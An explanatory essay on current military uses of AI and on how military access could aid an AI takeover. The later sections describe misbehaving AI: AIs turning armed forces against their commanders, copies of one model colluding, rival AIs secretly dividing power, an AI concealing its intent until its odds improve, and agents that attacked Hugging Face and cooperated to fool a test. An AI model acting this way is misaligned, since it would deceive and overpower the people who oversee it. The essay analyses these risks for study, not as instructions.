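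User numbers are a poor measure of military power, because someone who asks a chatbot to shorten an email counts as much as someone who uses it to plan an operation. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that GenAI.mil began with Google's Gemini and that the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT at the end of August. Oliverio (2026) explains in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* that the platform's version of ChatGPT is for work with "controlled unclassified information". Such information is sensitive but not secret, which rules out most planning of attacks.

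Commanders have also used AI for planning in wartime. During Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran, US Transportation Command put data scientists and engineers in the operations centre that moves its troops and cargo. They built about 33 AI tools in two weeks, and about half are still in use. One summarised the previous day's aircraft and cargo movements in about 15 seconds, a job that had taken four to five hours of staff time. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026) notes that all these figures come from one official's interview with DefenseScoop and that nobody has independently confirmed them.

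In all of this work, a person decides whether to act on what the model proposes, although a commander who reads only the summary depends on what the model included. Cyber operations are closer to the use of force, because an agent that breaks into a network acts on the enemy directly. US Army Cyber Command has been building AI agents since April 2026 to run, defend and attack networks. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that a human was still checking all of their work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). His staff decide task by task what an agent may do on its own, and they expect to allow more as the agents improve. Dubber and Lazar worried about military cyber agents that work without these checks.

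The US Marine Corps is testing networks of AI agents intended to help battalions and smaller units make quick decisions when they have lost contact with their commanders. Report's *Pentaqon süni intellekti zirehli texnikaya və dəniz dronlarına inteqrasiya etməyi planlaşdırır* (2026), an Azerbaijani news article, summarises this from a review of ten projects by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. The article doesn't suggest that the agents will control weapons.

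### Recommending targets

The US military uses the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, to find and rank targets. The system has been in development since 2017 and has mainly used computer vision, a narrow kind of AI that picks out objects such as vehicles in images. More recently, it has also included general-purpose models.

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images. According to the official, staff could originally process fewer than 100 targets a day. Computer vision raised this to 1,000, and Claude raised it to 5,000 by simplifying the operators' work.

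US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (Foreign Policy, 2026) reports that AI tools also combined intelligence reports and helped to build strike packages, the groups of aircraft and weapons for a raid.

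American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, about 340 a day. If staff really could process 5,000 targets a day, about 15 times as many, then something other than target processing must have limited the bombing, such as the supply of aircraft and munitions or commanders' choices.

Commanders still approve the strikes, but software that proposes targets faster leaves less time for each approval. Suppose 50 officers each spend ten hours a day reviewing targets. They would have 30 minutes for each target if there were 1,000 a day, but only six minutes if there were 5,000. The number of officers is invented, but review time per target will shrink unless the military adds reviewers as fast as it adds targets.

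An American airstrike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 175 children and teachers, and the military has opened a formal investigation. Steckler mentions the strike when he discusses human oversight, but he gives no evidence that AI selected the school. Maven has made the US military much better at finding targets, but that is only a small part of winning a war. Steckler argues that faster targeting did not produce strategic success in Iran, just as hundreds of thousands of attack flights did not in Vietnam.

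Ukraine and NATO are working on similar tools, according to Kárpátalja.ma's Hungarian-language report *A dróntámadások előrejelzésén dolgozik Ukrajna és a NATO*. They have developed a model that forecasts where Russia will use drones near the front, based on past data, the weather and the state of the fighting. Ukrainian forces are still testing another model, which generates several options for an artillery operation and compares them.

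### The last 500 metres

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers it by watching video from its camera. The radio link often fails near the target, because of jamming or because the drone is flying too low for the signal to reach it. Several companies therefore sell small computers that can finish the attack without the pilot.

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test in a field outside Kyiv of one such drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, which would carry explosives in combat. The pilot flew it by hand, found an old car that a colleague was driving along a dirt road, and selected the car as the target. When a red flash on the screen showed that the drone had locked on, the pilot let go of the control stick and the drone flew itself to the car, adjusting its course as the car moved.

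The software takes over for up to the last 500 metres, which a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers in 18 seconds. The software's neural network has learned from combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the company that makes the software, says it is very different from the AI in the data centres that power Claude. He calls these drones "sort of calculators", no more likely to start an uprising than a warehouse full of shells. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but nothing in the test suggests that the drone could plan.

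Terminal guidance, as engineers call this, is cheap enough to spread quickly. Azhnyuk's company sells its guidance modules for about $300 each. Steckler cites a 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another American think tank, which found that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Take the middle of each range and suppose that the drone itself costs $500. Without the module, each arrival costs

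$500 ÷ 0.15 = about $3,300,

and with it,

$800 ÷ 0.75 = about $1,070.

The module saves more than it costs. But a drone that reaches its target does not always destroy it, and CSIS found that the strikes were still not very precise.

Azhnyuk, a drone manufacturer, told NPR that Ukraine will make over 7 million FPV drones in 2026, or more than 19,000 a day (Kakissis, 2026, *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield*). Steckler says Ukraine uses about 9,000 a day. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because Azhnyuk's is a manufacturer's forecast of production rather than a measure of use.

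Ukraine does not appear to publish the share of its drones that have autonomous guidance. In the LB.ua interview *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* ("It is already impossible to stop development", 2026), Maksym Savanevskyi cites Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, as saying that the use of drones with some autonomy grew tenfold in half a year. The starting share is not given, so this could mean a rise from 0.5 to 5 per cent or from 5 to 50 per cent. The lower figures are more likely because, according to Steckler, drones that rely entirely on a pilot vastly outnumber semi-autonomous ones.

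### Weapons that choose their own targets

The drone in NPR's test is not an autonomous weapon as defined at the start, because the pilot picked the car. Savanevskyi divides autonomy into several tasks: navigating to an area, detecting an object, identifying it, tracking it, deciding to attack, and attacking. Many drones can do several of these, but a guided weapon becomes autonomous when it makes the decision to attack.

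Russia may already have used a drone that decided by itself to strike. A few weeks before the interview, which LB.ua published on 7 October, a Russian Molniya drone hit a person at a petrol station. It carried a small computer, an Nvidia Jetson, loaded with images of the terrain and code that specified which types of target to recognise and attack. Savanevskyi says specialists concluded that the drone had made the decision to strike by itself. They seem to have based this on its hardware and code, and he doesn't explain how they ruled out a human pilot. He doubts that Russia uses such weapons on a large scale yet, though he says his information is incomplete.

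Experts disagree about how common these weapons are. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported in June that drones in Ukraine were increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming cut them off from their pilots. Kateryna Bondar, a former Ukrainian adviser now at CSIS, said autonomous technology still fell short of its promise, according to Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*. Steckler writes that all unmanned systems in Ukraine still need at least one human pilot.

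These accounts can all be true. A drone may need someone to launch it and fly it most of the way, but still be able to pick a target if the link fails. Some drones can also have a new feature while most attacks still depend on a pilot. Swarms, in which drones coordinate with each other, are less advanced than many headlines suggest. In January 2026 the head of Azhnyuk's company called the state of swarming "overstated".

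The decision to fire is easier to automate in air defence, because fewer civilians are in the sky and an incoming missile leaves little time for a human to decide. Navies have had guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically since about 1980. Ukraine now has more than a dozen robotic anti-aircraft turrets near Kyiv that use AI and computer vision to defend against jet-powered attack drones on their final approach, according to NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026). Such a turret could kill people if it mistook a friendly aircraft for a drone, but its position and range limit the damage it could do.

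### Nuclear warning and command

Governments publish little about the software in their nuclear forces. Computers have helped interpret data from early-warning sensors for decades, including those on the Soviet satellites that raised the false alarm of 1983. A person still has to judge whether a warning is real, and leaders decide whether to launch. Russia's semi-automatic Perimeter system is the partial exception.

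No government has announced that it lets a general-purpose model make any part of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control over that decision. Their agreement does not rule out using AI to analyse sensor data or prepare options for a president. Because this work is secret, the lack of public evidence is a weaker reason to doubt that nuclear forces use AI this way than it would be for drones.

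### Who decides what

| Use | What the software decides | What a person decides | Kind of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis and planning | What to put in a summary, and which options to suggest | Whether to trust it, and what to do | General-purpose |
| Army cyber operations | How to carry out an assigned task | Which tasks to assign; for now, people check all the work | Agents, probably built on general-purpose models |
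| Target recommendation | Which objects look like targets, and which to rank highest | Which targets to strike | Narrow image recognition and general-purpose models |
| Last stage of a drone's flight | How to steer to the target | Which target to attack | Narrow |
| Weapons that choose targets | Which object to attack, among types that people specified | Where to send the weapon, and what types it may attack | Narrow |
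| Nuclear warning and command | Whether sensor data looks like an attack | Whether the warning is real, and whether to launch | Mostly undisclosed; no announced role for general-purpose models in launch decisions |

The AI systems that act most directly on weapons are the least capable. A drone's computer controls an explosive for a few seconds, but it could use that control only to hit the object in front of it. Claude can do far more, but in Maven it produces a list of targets that people can reject. Highly capable AI comes closest to large-scale force in target recommendation, where one system can influence thousands of strikes.

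This separation is partly due to hardware. A small drone cannot carry the computer or battery that a larger model needs, and models that can reason take far longer to reach a decision than combat allows. Steckler thinks larger aircraft, such as the YFQ-44A, an uncrewed companion for fighter jets, have room for the computers and sensors that capable autonomy requires, and that such autonomy is probably achievable soon. Company rules also keep the two apart to some extent. For example, OpenAI bars the military from using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

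### Budgets and new commands

Congress approved about $1 trillion for US defence in 2026, but it is hard to say how much of the defence budget goes to autonomous weapons. The Trump administration asked for $1.5 trillion for 2027, though the top Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee expected the final figure to be closer to $1 trillion, according to Defense Daily. The request includes $4.2 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure", meaning the military's own computing facilities. Congress had not approved this funding when Steckler wrote.

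Individual programmes give a better idea of the scale:

a) *Replicator.* The Biden administration launched this programme in 2023 to deliver thousands of autonomous systems within two years. By August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, attack drones that cost about $100,000 each and had struggled in Ukraine. Replicator had no budget line of its own and drew on money that the armed services already had.

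b) *Drone Dominance.* The Pentagon is offering more than $1 billion in contracts for cheap drones. A Ukrainian maker working with a British partner won the first competition with 99.3 points out of 100, over ten points ahead of the next entry. Its drone trails a fibre-optic cable to its pilot, so the most successful entry was not an autonomous one.

c) *LUCAS.* A small American company copied Iran's Shahed attack drone under a $30 million contract, and the military used the result in combat less than a year later.

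Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. It would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. An internal memo sets a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, though the memo says that Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act. The memo is about building and supplying unmanned systems in large numbers, not giving AI command of US forces, and a human officer will lead the headquarters.

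### China

There is more reliable public information about China's drone industry than about which decisions its armed forces leave to AI. Chinese companies make more than 80 per cent of the world's commercial drones and 90 per cent of those sold in the United States, according to Steckler. American manufacturers also depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. In a long war, China could therefore probably produce far more drones than the United States, autonomous or not.

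Steckler cites reports that Chinese forces also train soldiers to counter an enemy's AI by corrupting its data and exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) draws on Chinese-language military doctrine and argues that the American problem in adopting military AI is institutional, not technological. Doctrine is useful evidence of how an army wants to fight, but it does not show what equipment its units have or how well it works. Nobody outside China can fill in the table above for Chinese forces with much confidence.

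### Why armed forces delegate more

In Ukraine, the main reason for letting drones finish attacks by themselves is jamming, which cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. Savanevskyi says this kind of jamming is useless against a drone whose onboard computer makes every decision, so the defender has to shoot it down. American planners expect the same problem. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026), a report for the Atlantic Council, recommends that the US military assume most of its future operations will take place with poor communications or none.

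Armies have ways to counter jamming without letting drones choose their targets. Both sides in Ukraine fly some drones on long fibre-optic cables, which keep the pilot in control. Terminal guidance also solves much of the problem, because the pilot chooses the target before the drone steers itself over the last stretch. Jamming gives armies a reason to let the drone choose only when the pilot loses contact before finding anything to attack.

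People also delegate decisions to software because it is fast. Azhnyuk says that an enemy's systems could make decisions in microseconds, while human control takes "minutes, hours and sometimes days". This contrast is exaggerated for most of the war, since a drone still needs minutes to reach its target. It is more convincing for defence against fast missiles, or for a headquarters that has to sort through thousands of reports. American pilots told Steckler that they waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Most of the increase came from stricter rules of engagement, which an army can change without AI.

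Ukraine also needs many drone pilots. It trained more than 50,000 in 2025 and continues to recruit. Soldiers say an FPV pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective, and one analyst estimates that at least 80 per cent of a mission's success depends on the pilot's skill. Software that handles the hardest part of the flight could make novices more useful and eventually let one person control several drones, although Steckler says this has not yet happened in Ukraine. The continued recruitment is some of the best evidence that autonomous drones have not replaced pilots.

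Even people who dislike autonomous weapons may build them because they fear that an enemy will. Azhnyuk argues that if Russia used AI in its decisions and Ukraine refused to, Ukraine would lose and have no chance to debate the ethics. A British ministry is considering whether to drop its rule that people must always choose targets, and Semafor quotes one of its officials as saying that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop." Graham reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer has rejected calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament". Savanevskyi compares autonomy to the Manhattan Project and thinks that a lead in autonomy could deter attacks as nuclear weapons have.

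This argument can keep both sides building weapons even if neither has much evidence about the other, because each new weapon gives the rival a reason to build its next one. It is also too broad. Ukraine's losses show that it needs drones that resist jamming, but they don't show which other decisions Britain or the United States should hand over to AI.

### What slows them down

Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer and now a researcher at GovAI, interviewed American officials, engineers and Ukrainian soldiers. He groups the obstacles to AI in the US military under eight headings: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and human oversight. He uses autonomous drones as his case study.

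One technical problem is limited computing power. The best models that can run on a small onboard computer detect objects about 30 per cent less well than their laboratory versions. Enemies also try to deceive the models. American marines once fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees, and both armies in Ukraine use inflatable and plywood decoys. Savanevskyi argues that decoys fool human pilots too, and that engineers can quickly retrain a model to recognise them. Retraining may work against known decoys, but soldiers will keep inventing new ones.

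Habit can lead an army to adopt useful technology late and to keep technology that works poorly. In 2014 the US Army began pairing Apache helicopters with an ageing surveillance drone, the Shadow. The drone took too long to launch and could not fly in weather that the Apache could handle, so some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war. The Army still named one squadron its top aviation battalion partly because of its commitment to the pairing, and it continued the programme until 2025. Ukrainian leaders also resisted first-person-view (FPV) drones at first, but changed their minds when frontline units needed them.

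Industrial limits are a different kind of obstacle because leaders cannot remove them quickly by giving orders. A Ukrainian electronics worker earns about $500 a month, while a comparable American earns more than $5,000. One manufacturer told reporters that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive" because the government restricts Chinese parts in weapons.

Armies also have to test new systems and persuade soldiers to trust them. Ukraine has cut its approval process from one or two years to as little as two weeks. One soldier told Steckler that if a cheap drone fails, "we simply stop using it". That approach would be reckless for a system that controls many weapons at once. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship delayed an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat.

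Software has spread much faster than Steckler's drone examples suggest, although he thinks these obstacles apply to military AI in general. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil 54 days after ordering it, while the Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test. A model that produces summaries needs no factory, and staff can try it without first rewriting the Army's doctrine. The obstacles are therefore likely to delay robotic weapons for longer than they delay AI advice on whom to attack.

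The Pentagon is also losing some of the people who could slow adoption for good reasons. In May 2025 it ordered its weapons-testing office to cut nearly 74 per cent of its staff and 80 per cent of its budget. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office overseeing the Pentagon's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. Steckler wants the Pentagon to speed up buying and training but expand testing, because soldiers will not use systems they don't trust.

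He expects a major war to quickly remove most political and bureaucratic resistance, as Pearl Harbor did in 1941. Shortages of batteries and chips would remain, and commanders would still refuse equipment that endangered their own troops. In the first months of such a war, the United States would probably have many more cheap drones with human pilots than fully autonomous ones, along with AI advice at nearly every headquarters.

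## How would military access change a takeover attempt?

An AI with military access would start with some of the military power it would otherwise have to seize, build or persuade people to give it. How much this helps depends on what the access allows. A model that ranks targets for an officer influences a war but can't fire weapons, while one that passes orders to thousands of drones could direct them against its own commanders.

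### Starting with an army

Timothy Lee objected that workers, suppliers and local officials would notice a secret arms factory. That objection does not apply if people give the AI its weapons. If an AI ran a country's drone fleet, taxpayers would buy its ammunition, engineers would maintain its computers and soldiers would guard them. The AI would only have to keep control of the fleet when its commanders tried to take it back.

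Ajeya Cotra explains why governments might grant this much access even if they disliked the idea. In a post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she writes that the police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. For the same reason, she thinks, developers will need AI to fix security flaws as fast as other AI finds them, and auditors will need it to spot fraud too fast or too subtle for people to catch. She expects every country's armed forces to become wholly dependent on AI to defend against other countries' AI-run forces.

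A government in that position could not easily switch off a misbehaving system, because doing so would leave the country undefended. The difficulty would depend on how much its armed forces relied on the system. A headquarters that uses AI to find targets faster could return to its slower methods. An air force that had dismissed its pilots, and faced an enemy that attacked faster than people could respond, would have no fallback. Early design choices also matter, since Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that armed forces have little room to improve how they oversee a system once it is in service.

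Cotra also worries that armed forces and police could come to rely on one company's AI. The leading companies have been within a few months of each other, so their models are fairly interchangeable. But if AI greatly sped up AI research, a few months could become a huge lead in capability, and only the leading company's AI might be able to defend people against that same AI. If that company had trained its AI to obey the chief executive, she writes, the effect would be like having foreign double agents run the whole government. A misaligned AI in the same position would pose a similar danger even if the executive were loyal.

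### Soldiers who might refuse

Anyone who wants to seize a country by force needs other people to carry out orders, and those people may refuse. Military coups are rare in established democracies because citizens and soldiers resist them, according to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Tom Davidson of Forethought about his research. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work that now requires soldiers and officials.

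Suppose an illegal order must pass through five officers, and each has a 60 per cent chance of carrying it out. The chance that it gets through all five is

0.6^5 = 7.8%.

If obedient software replaces four of the officers, the chance rises to 60 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real officers do not decide independently. Singh's work on coups suggests that they watch one another, so one public refusal can lead to many. A drone that receives an order over its network responds regardless of what the other drones do.

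Davidson and his co-authors wrote about people seizing power, but an AI that issued the orders itself would meet less resistance for the same reason. It might also benefit from someone else's coup. One reader of the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* argues that a plotter would have to trust the AI with force just when he was least able to use people to control it, so a misaligned AI could keep the power for itself. The reader accepts that if the AI handed power back to the plotter instead, this would be some evidence that its developers had aligned it.

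*Ghost in the Machine* (2025) observes that Western armed forces are losing people while their machines become more numerous and sophisticated. But replacing soldiers with machines removes the chance that an order will be refused only if the machines obey. A well-designed AI might refuse an unlawful order more reliably than a frightened conscript would. That would protect people against a general who plans a coup, but not against a misaligned AI that gives the order itself, unless other systems or people have to carry it out.

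### The same model in many units

An army usually survives the loss or mutiny of a few units because the rest can deal with them. This protection is weaker if every unit runs the same software. Suppose 100 units each use an AI that has a 2 per cent chance of turning on its commanders during a crisis. If the failures are independent, two units turn on average, and the chance that half the army turns is practically zero. If all 100 run copies of one model that behave alike, the average is still two, but there is a 2 per cent chance that every unit turns at once.

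Outside attackers could exploit the same uniformity. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) discussed security problems in humanoid robots from the Chinese company Unitree and pointed out that a hostile superintelligence could take over all the company's robots worldwide and use them for surveillance and coordinated operations. Software updates add to the risk, because one faulty or malicious update can reach thousands of machines before anyone has seen how it behaves in one.

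Identical models could also fail together without trying to take power. A shared fault might make every drone freeze, which could lose a war but wouldn't put anyone new in control. A takeover requires the copies to work towards a common aim. The agents that attacked Hugging Face readily cooperated, although they only had to agree on how to fool a test.

### Warnings that stay secret

OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed much about the July 2026 attack, though MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes that major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. A defence ministry that discovered something similar in a weapons programme would have strong reasons to classify it, since the details would show enemies how to attack the system. Researchers at other laboratories might then keep training models with the same fault.

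In September 2026, the CNN reporter Katie Bo Lillis wrote that the US military had set out to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an AI-assisted intelligence report. According to her post, reproduced in *The Real Danger Of AI* (Johnstone, 2026), the AI had made up the report's claim that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the mistake "almost started a war". Although the incident was an error, not an attempt to gain power, it is relevant here because the public learned of it from unnamed sources, and a similar incident could have stayed unknown without a leak.

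In April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that within a couple of years the agency's analysts would work with AI "co-workers" that help draft key judgments, according to Lawfare. An AI that slanted those drafts could mislead a president about a rival country, or about AI itself, and almost nobody would have permission to check them against the original reports.

Openness doesn't guarantee a response to warning signs, however. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes AI systems trying to escape or avoid modification in laboratory tests, and says the world reacted with "a collective shrug". It suggests this was partly because the early signs appeared in the least worrying way possible, in contrived tests and only some of the time. Secrecy can also hinder an AI, since classified networks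 have few outside connections and an AI that one agency runs may be unable to contact copies in another.

### Rival armies with cooperative AIs

An AI in command of one country's forces would still face other countries, some of which have nuclear weapons. It could try to disarm them with better technology, but the political scientist James Fearon doubts that this would work. He argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome (reported in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

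Cotra suggests that the AIs running the American and Chinese armed forces might cooperate against both governments instead of fighting. Companies are likely to train these AIs in broadly similar ways, and the training could easily reward them for undermining human control. If both were severely misaligned, each could gain more from sharing power with the other than from serving people, even if they wanted different things.

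Her example is *AI 2027*, the scenario from the AI Futures Project. In one of its two endings, the American and Chinese AIs help their governments build large robot forces, then secretly agree to divide the future between themselves and present the deal to the governments as a peace treaty. A new AI, which both governments believe will enforce the treaty, gradually replaces the old ones and kills nearly everyone once it no longer needs people. The arms race gives the AIs factories and weapons, and the treaty removes the rivalry that might have led each government to check on the other's AI.

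The weak point is that each AI would have to trust the other to keep its side of the bargain and not expose the plot to its own government. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, discuss a proposal that AIs could prove their intentions by showing each other their source code, but object that an AI could fake the code. They think that AIs unable to verify each other's aims would arm against one another, perhaps in a long cold war. If AIs did find a reliable way to prove their intentions, people could probably use a similar method to check those intentions too, if people thought of it in time.

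### How better odds could change an AI's choice

All this assumes that the AI would attempt a takeover. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has developed a framework for judging when that would be rational. The AI must be able to make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see that takeover is possible. It must also care about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and be useful afterwards. A drone's targeting software meets none of these conditions, so giving it more powerful weapons would not lead it to attempt a takeover.

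For an AI that does meet them, the choice depends on five things:

a) how likely the attempt is to succeed (p);

b) how much the AI values what it would have after a success (S), which Carlsmith calls its ambition;

c) how it values the result of a failed attempt (F);

d) how strongly it objects to the acts that the attempt requires, such as lying or killing (I, for inhibitions);

e) how much it values its best option without a takeover (B).

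In a simplified version, the AI attempts a takeover if

pS + (1 − p)F − I > B.

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, continuing to work for people at 50, and a failed attempt at 0, because its developers would delete it. Its inhibitions subtract 10 from the value of making an attempt. If p is its chance of success, it will make the attempt only if 100p − 10 is more than 50, so it needs better than a 60 per cent chance. Without military access, it might have a 20 per cent chance and behave well. If access raised the chance to 65 per cent, it would attack, even though its aims had not changed.

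In the same example, a 65 per cent chance of success would not be enough if the AI's inhibitions counted for 30 against a takeover instead of 10, or if its life under human control were worth 70 to it instead of 50. With either change, it would need better than an 80 per cent chance. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments about AI risk leave out these details because they assume that a superintelligence could take over very easily and in many ways. Even slight ambition could outweigh everything else if success were nearly certain, but the AI's particular motives matter much more at lower odds.

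Military access could change an AI's willingness to attempt a takeover as well as its odds of success. Some AIs might be able to take over only by lying and breaking into computers, and developers could train them to strongly dislike both. An AI with legitimate command of weapons might not have to do either until the last moment. Armed forces also need weapons that work, so they may not want an AI with a strong aversion to killing. And if people couldn't safely shut the AI down after a failed attempt, failure would be less bad for it. On the other hand, an AI that already has influence and resources might see less to gain from taking more.

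An AI that expects people to give it more weapons next year has a good reason to delay any takeover attempt. If it behaves well today, it may share people's aims, or its odds of success may be too low, and the two cases would look the same until the odds changed. This is hard to test because developers cannot safely give an AI command of an army to see how it behaves.

### Would an AI look for weapons anyway?

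Withholding weapons from an advanced AI would only delay it if it would arm itself anyway. Turchin and Denkenberger come close to saying that it would. They build on the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's argument that AIs with very different goals would develop some of the same subgoals, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation, because these help with almost any goal. Turchin and Denkenberger add militarisation to the list, which they define as creating instruments that can kill an opponent or change his will without negotiation. These instruments include software as well as bombs.

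Turchin and Denkenberger start from an AI whose goals cover the whole world or have no limit in space or time. Such goals will conflict with what others want, so the AI's opponents could include its creators, who might switch it off, governments, other teams that might build a competitor, and any rival AI that already exists. Rivals could appear quickly. If 1,000 teams finished at random times during one year, the first and second systems would typically arrive about eight hours apart, though they accept that most teams are working on narrow AI. An AI under this pressure might choose a crude and violent plan because it lacked time to work out a better one.

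They think even a benevolent AI could follow this path, because it might decide that the good it could do after winning justified killing some people. They compare this reasoning to that of communism, which had millions of victims. They also warn that an AI might create simpler automatic weapons and then crash, leaving the weapons to continue the war without it.

Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist who edited the book containing Turchin and Denkenberger's chapter, thought an AI was unlikely to build its own military infrastructure because people would see it. He expected it to seize existing nuclear weapons or make something small. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that the AI might not have to hide, because it could work with its owners until they dominate the world together. An AI that rebelled early would have to escape from its owners and improve itself at the same time, with more enemies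 and fewer helpers. The owners most interested in domination are likely to be armed forces, so they think military projects have an advantage in the race to build the first very powerful AI.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad rejects the general form of this argument. He separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents would therefore pursue power, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. An argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, and Thorstad thinks its defenders have mostly supported the first. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

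Thorstad accepts that training can give AIs aims that nobody intended. One simple agent that learned to open chests with keys also learned to value the keys themselves, and it collected keys while ignoring the chests. But he thinks a model that has learned from vast amounts of human writing is less likely to make such crude mistakes. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. Thorstad also argues that mathematical results by Alexander Turner and colleagues do not establish the catastrophic claim. Those results are meant to show that, for most possible goals, an agent does well to keep its options open.

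What GPT-4o wrote is weak evidence of what an AI would do. The models behind the July attack could presumably have explained why breaking into another company's servers is wrong, and they did it anyway. But they stopped targeting Hugging Face once it was no longer useful, which fits Thorstad's point that pursuing some power is very different from pursuing it without limit. Turchin and Denkenberger have shown why weapons would be useful to an AI that is already trying to dominate the world, but not that most advanced AIs would try. Keeping weapons away from AI might therefore do more than delay a takeover.

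### Why Steckler doubts it

Steckler, the former US Army officer who studied the obstacles to military AI, thinks a military takeover is unlikely even if an AI wanted one. His *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026) responds to Cotra's account of the Hugging Face attack and to similar stories from Ryan Greenblatt, Carl Shulman and others. He cites an August 2026 LessWrong post, *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, as a summary of this view. He agrees that escaped agents and hacked companies are serious, but he doubts that an AI would get from computer networks to physical force.

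For that step, he writes, an AI would have to want to take over, it would have to be able to defeat or deter armed forces, and people would have to be careless enough to give it the power to do so. It could then follow one or more of three routes:

a) *It takes an existing arsenal.* In the most common version, the armed forces build AI-enabled drones and other systems and hand control of them to AI, which then turns them against people.

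b) *It builds its own arsenal.* It might construct automated factories, take over existing ones, or persuade enough people to make the weapons.

c) *It persuades armed forces not to fight.* It might threaten or manipulate leaders into ordering their troops to stand down, and the troops would have to comply. Or it might control something powerful enough, such as the American nuclear arsenal, that fighting back seemed too dangerous.

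Steckler accepts that a powerful enough AI might overcome any single obstacle on these routes. His main argument is that many unlikely things would have to happen, and that their "compounding unlikelihood" makes the worst outcomes improbable by default. Several of these events would also depend on slow changes in the physical world, which would give people time to become more alert to the danger.

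Steckler focuses mostly on the existing arsenal. The United States has more than 2 million troops and about 750 bases in some 80 foreign countries and territories. Its forces have thousands of combat aircraft, thousands of tanks and artillery pieces, hundreds of warships and millions of small arms. People operate most of this equipment, guard it physically and keep it disconnected from the internet. Steckler was one of hundreds of company commanders, and he was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and weapons. He writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

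The United States would have to replace much of this equipment with technology that is still theoretical to give an AI control of such a force. Even today's "AI-enabled" drones need people to switch them on or load them onto a catapult before they can fly. Steckler doubts that the Pentagon could change quickly even if it wanted to. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after the machine gun had made them obsolete, and the system for commanding nuclear forces used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

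Recent evidence supports him on the pace of change. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Pentagon had struggled to carry out reforms it had adopted to speed up delivery. Some of the costliest programmes had put off key decisions, and others had entered a fast-track process with technology that wasn't ready. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and vice president of CNAS, told Rodriguez in October 2025 that competition might eventually force militaries to hand control to machines, but that this would take decades. CNAS (2026) also expected the change to take decades, but its forecast is not independent of Scharre's because he works there.

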